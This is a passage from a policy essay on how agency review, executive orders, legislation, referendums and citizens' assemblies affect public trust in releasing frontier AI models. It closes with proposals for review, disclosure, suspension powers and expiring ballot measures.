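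Approval by an expert agency should increase trust in a model before its release, because people trusted a vaccine more after a thorough review. If the model later failed, the vaccine evidence suggests that people would turn against it more than against the agency, as long as the agency acted quickly and they believed it was independent. But if the agency had missed something obvious, Folger's theory predicts extra resentment, because people could easily imagine the agency doing its job.

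Even a good agency will before long approve a model that causes a serious incident. Suppose each model it approves has an independent 2% chance of causing one within a year, and it approves 20 models. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over three such years, it is about 70%. An agency that lets people believe approval means safety is therefore likely to lose their trust.

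Under an executive mandate, reactions are likely to depend more on party. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine discouraged Democrats and encouraged Republicans, and opinions of a model he had personally cleared could divide in the same way, whether it behaved well or badly. This split isn't inevitable, since 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans in the June poll supported a formal review process. It depends on whether people see the decision as the government's or the president's.

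A procedure can make people feel fairly treated only if they can see it, so a secret framework can't earn the White House much credit for a well-behaved model. If a model proved harmful, officials would have trouble showing that they had looked for the fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of the executive order, which lets the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, without any outside check.

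Blocking a model is also harder to justify than allowing one. When the government held back Fable, users noticed the loss immediately, but if the block prevented an attack, nobody can identify that attack.

Congress is more likely to write the rules than to approve individual models. The Swedish experiments found that people accepted decisions by experts and by politicians about equally, so a statute probably wouldn't make people much more forgiving. A statute would settle whether the government has the right to decide, which is now in doubt. The delegation experiments suggest that legislators could pass much of the blame for a serious incident to the agency they had created. After years without serious problems, most people would forget that the law existed, and legislators would get little credit for it.

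A vote would probably make the decision seem fairer without making opponents much more willing to accept it. If the technology then works, evidence from Afghan villages suggests that people who voted may think better of their leaders a year later. We have only predictions, and no direct evidence, of how people would react if it caused harm. "Yes" voters might blame the company for misleading them, and "no" voters could also blame the majority. The state might also be slow to act. In Austria, politicians acted as if only another referendum could undo the first.

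A citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on a question, also makes a decision seem fairer, but mostly when the authorities follow its advice. If harm followed, I expect people would put little blame on the members, because they have no continuing role and few people know their names. People would blame the government for following bad advice, and blame it more for ignoring good advice. If the assembly had warned of the exact fault, Folger's theory would again predict extra resentment.

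### Voting on rules instead of releases

Frontier models come out too quickly for a vote on each one. Fable and GPT-5.6 both appeared in June 2026. The Swiss first voted on their Covid law nine months after parliament passed it, and a company would normally replace a model within that time. Expert reviewers can keep up more easily. OpenAI waited twelve days between its limited preview and the government's go-ahead, and American regulators took 21 days to review the Pfizer vaccine.

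Voters could instead decide when a review is necessary and who does it. Two of the November data center measures work roughly this way. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the trigger for one site is a cost above $450 million. An AI version might require outside testing of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The ballot measure would set the trigger, and an agency would test whether a model had reached it.

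Dangerous capabilities are harder to verify than acres or megawatts, because whether they are found depends on who tests for them and how hard they try. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to measure, but it would go out of date as developers learned to build stronger models with less computing power. The agency would therefore keep a good deal of discretion, and voters who thought they had settled the matter might later feel cheated.

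The United States has no national referendum either, so the vote would have to be in a state. A California ballot measure could regulate many of the leading companies, but it would also affect users in Texas and France, who could not vote on it. Within California, Waymo's complaint about a patchwork of county rules would apply even more strongly to a model people use over the internet.

Some models also can't be withdrawn. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration planned to leave lower-cost open models out of its review. These models may pose less danger than the strongest ones, but if the government is wrong about one of them, it will have little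 chance to correct the mistake. Because safeguards after release are weaker for open models, the decision before release needs to be better.

### When companies asked the public

AI companies have experimented with public input for several years. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews these projects in an essay that argues for doing much more (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*).

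In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a model on them, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. The same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting people. Landemore, who advised the program, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2022 Meta had held online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and it later ran two smaller forums on generative AI.

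These projects asked how a model should behave, but none let participants decide whether the company should release it. Participants' influence could also be temporary. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with advice from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had shown in 2023 that using principles from the public could work, but it was free not to do so again.

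Landemore proposes to go further, in three stages. First, AI systems would consult people around the world and draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. Participants would then discuss and revise the draft online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the draft. The resulting principles would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in that courts could not enforce them, but governments could be embarrassed for ignoring them.

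She acknowledges that the people who respond may not represent humanity and that the systems summarizing their views have values of their own. It's also a little odd to rely on the companies' platforms to find out how to govern the companies. She thinks speed justifies starting there, and that slower, more independent stages can correct the first draft. This works only if those stages have the power to overrule it.

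### Placating people and owing them a say

MacCoun's warning applies to these projects. The judge in his story gave the plaintiff a hearing that could not change her settlement, and she left satisfied. A company could do the same by interviewing millions of people about AI after it had chosen a release date. If the interviews made people less angry about a dangerous model, they would do harm, because public anger helps get dangerous products withdrawn.

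A procedure that increases public acceptance is not always better. Greater acceptance helps people benefit from a safe and useful model, but we should want people to object to an unsafe one. Someone who chooses between procedures only by how calm the public will be can't distinguish these cases.

Landemore has a different reason for asking people. She argues that we "owe people a say" in something that will disrupt their lives. That reason would hold even if having a say left them just as angry. On this view, the small effects in the Swedish experiments are not an argument against voting, because people weren't given the right to vote to make them accept losing more easily.

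Most people may not be demanding a say in AI decisions, however. In Fathom's survey, community input in these decisions ranked well below priorities such as child safety and corporate accountability. Arnesen's stealth democracy argument suggests they would rather have someone competent decide. I don't think this refutes Landemore's view, because people can be owed a say even if they aren't eager to use it. But it's a reason to doubt that consultation can replace safety testing or liability, which people seem to want more.

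Given these two concerns, a public process can be tested by asking whether the input could have changed the decision. MacCoun's judge fails this test, as would a company that asked users about a model it was certain to release. A binding vote passes, and so does an agency hearing if the agency has the power and time to act on what it hears. San Diego's transit system got the staff to read its objections to Waymo, but the rules made most of them irrelevant.

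### What a better system could look like

Legislators or voters should decide general questions, such as which risks are unacceptable and when a model needs review. An expert agency should then apply those decisions to each model within a fixed period. This gives the public influence over the values involved without requiring it to read test results every few weeks.

Someone outside the agency should check its work. For the current system, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centers assess the tests, because these centers don't depend on money from the developers, and that another agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. The public trusts independent experts more than officials, so outside review might make the agency more credible as well as more accurate. It would also take more time and money.

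When the agency approves a model, it should publish what it tested, which kinds of harm it still expects and what would make it suspend approval. It might have to leave out details that would help attackers. People could then judge a first incident against a risk they had known about, as in Folger's example of the die. The Mechanical Turk experiment suggests that publishing the risks could make people angrier after a failure. I'd still publish them, because withholding them to avoid anger would leave people uninformed.

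Somebody also needs the power to stop a model quickly, and the company needs a way to contest the order. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. People harmed by a model should be able to trigger a review too. England's exam algorithm shows how badly things can go when the people affected have no effective way to contest a result.

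Ballot measures on AI should offer conditions as well as a yes or no, and they should expire. Letting voters choose rules on noise, water and electricity for data centers would show whether people oppose the buildings or the way companies run them. Setting a date for a second vote would let a state correct a mistake rather than ignore the first result, as Taiwan did.

Whoever runs the system should also survey the same people before and after incidents, with separate questions about the model, the company and the body that approved it. The voluntary framework of August 2026 would have been a good first case, but the administration kept the framework's rules secret, so researchers can't accurately tell respondents what procedure they are judging.
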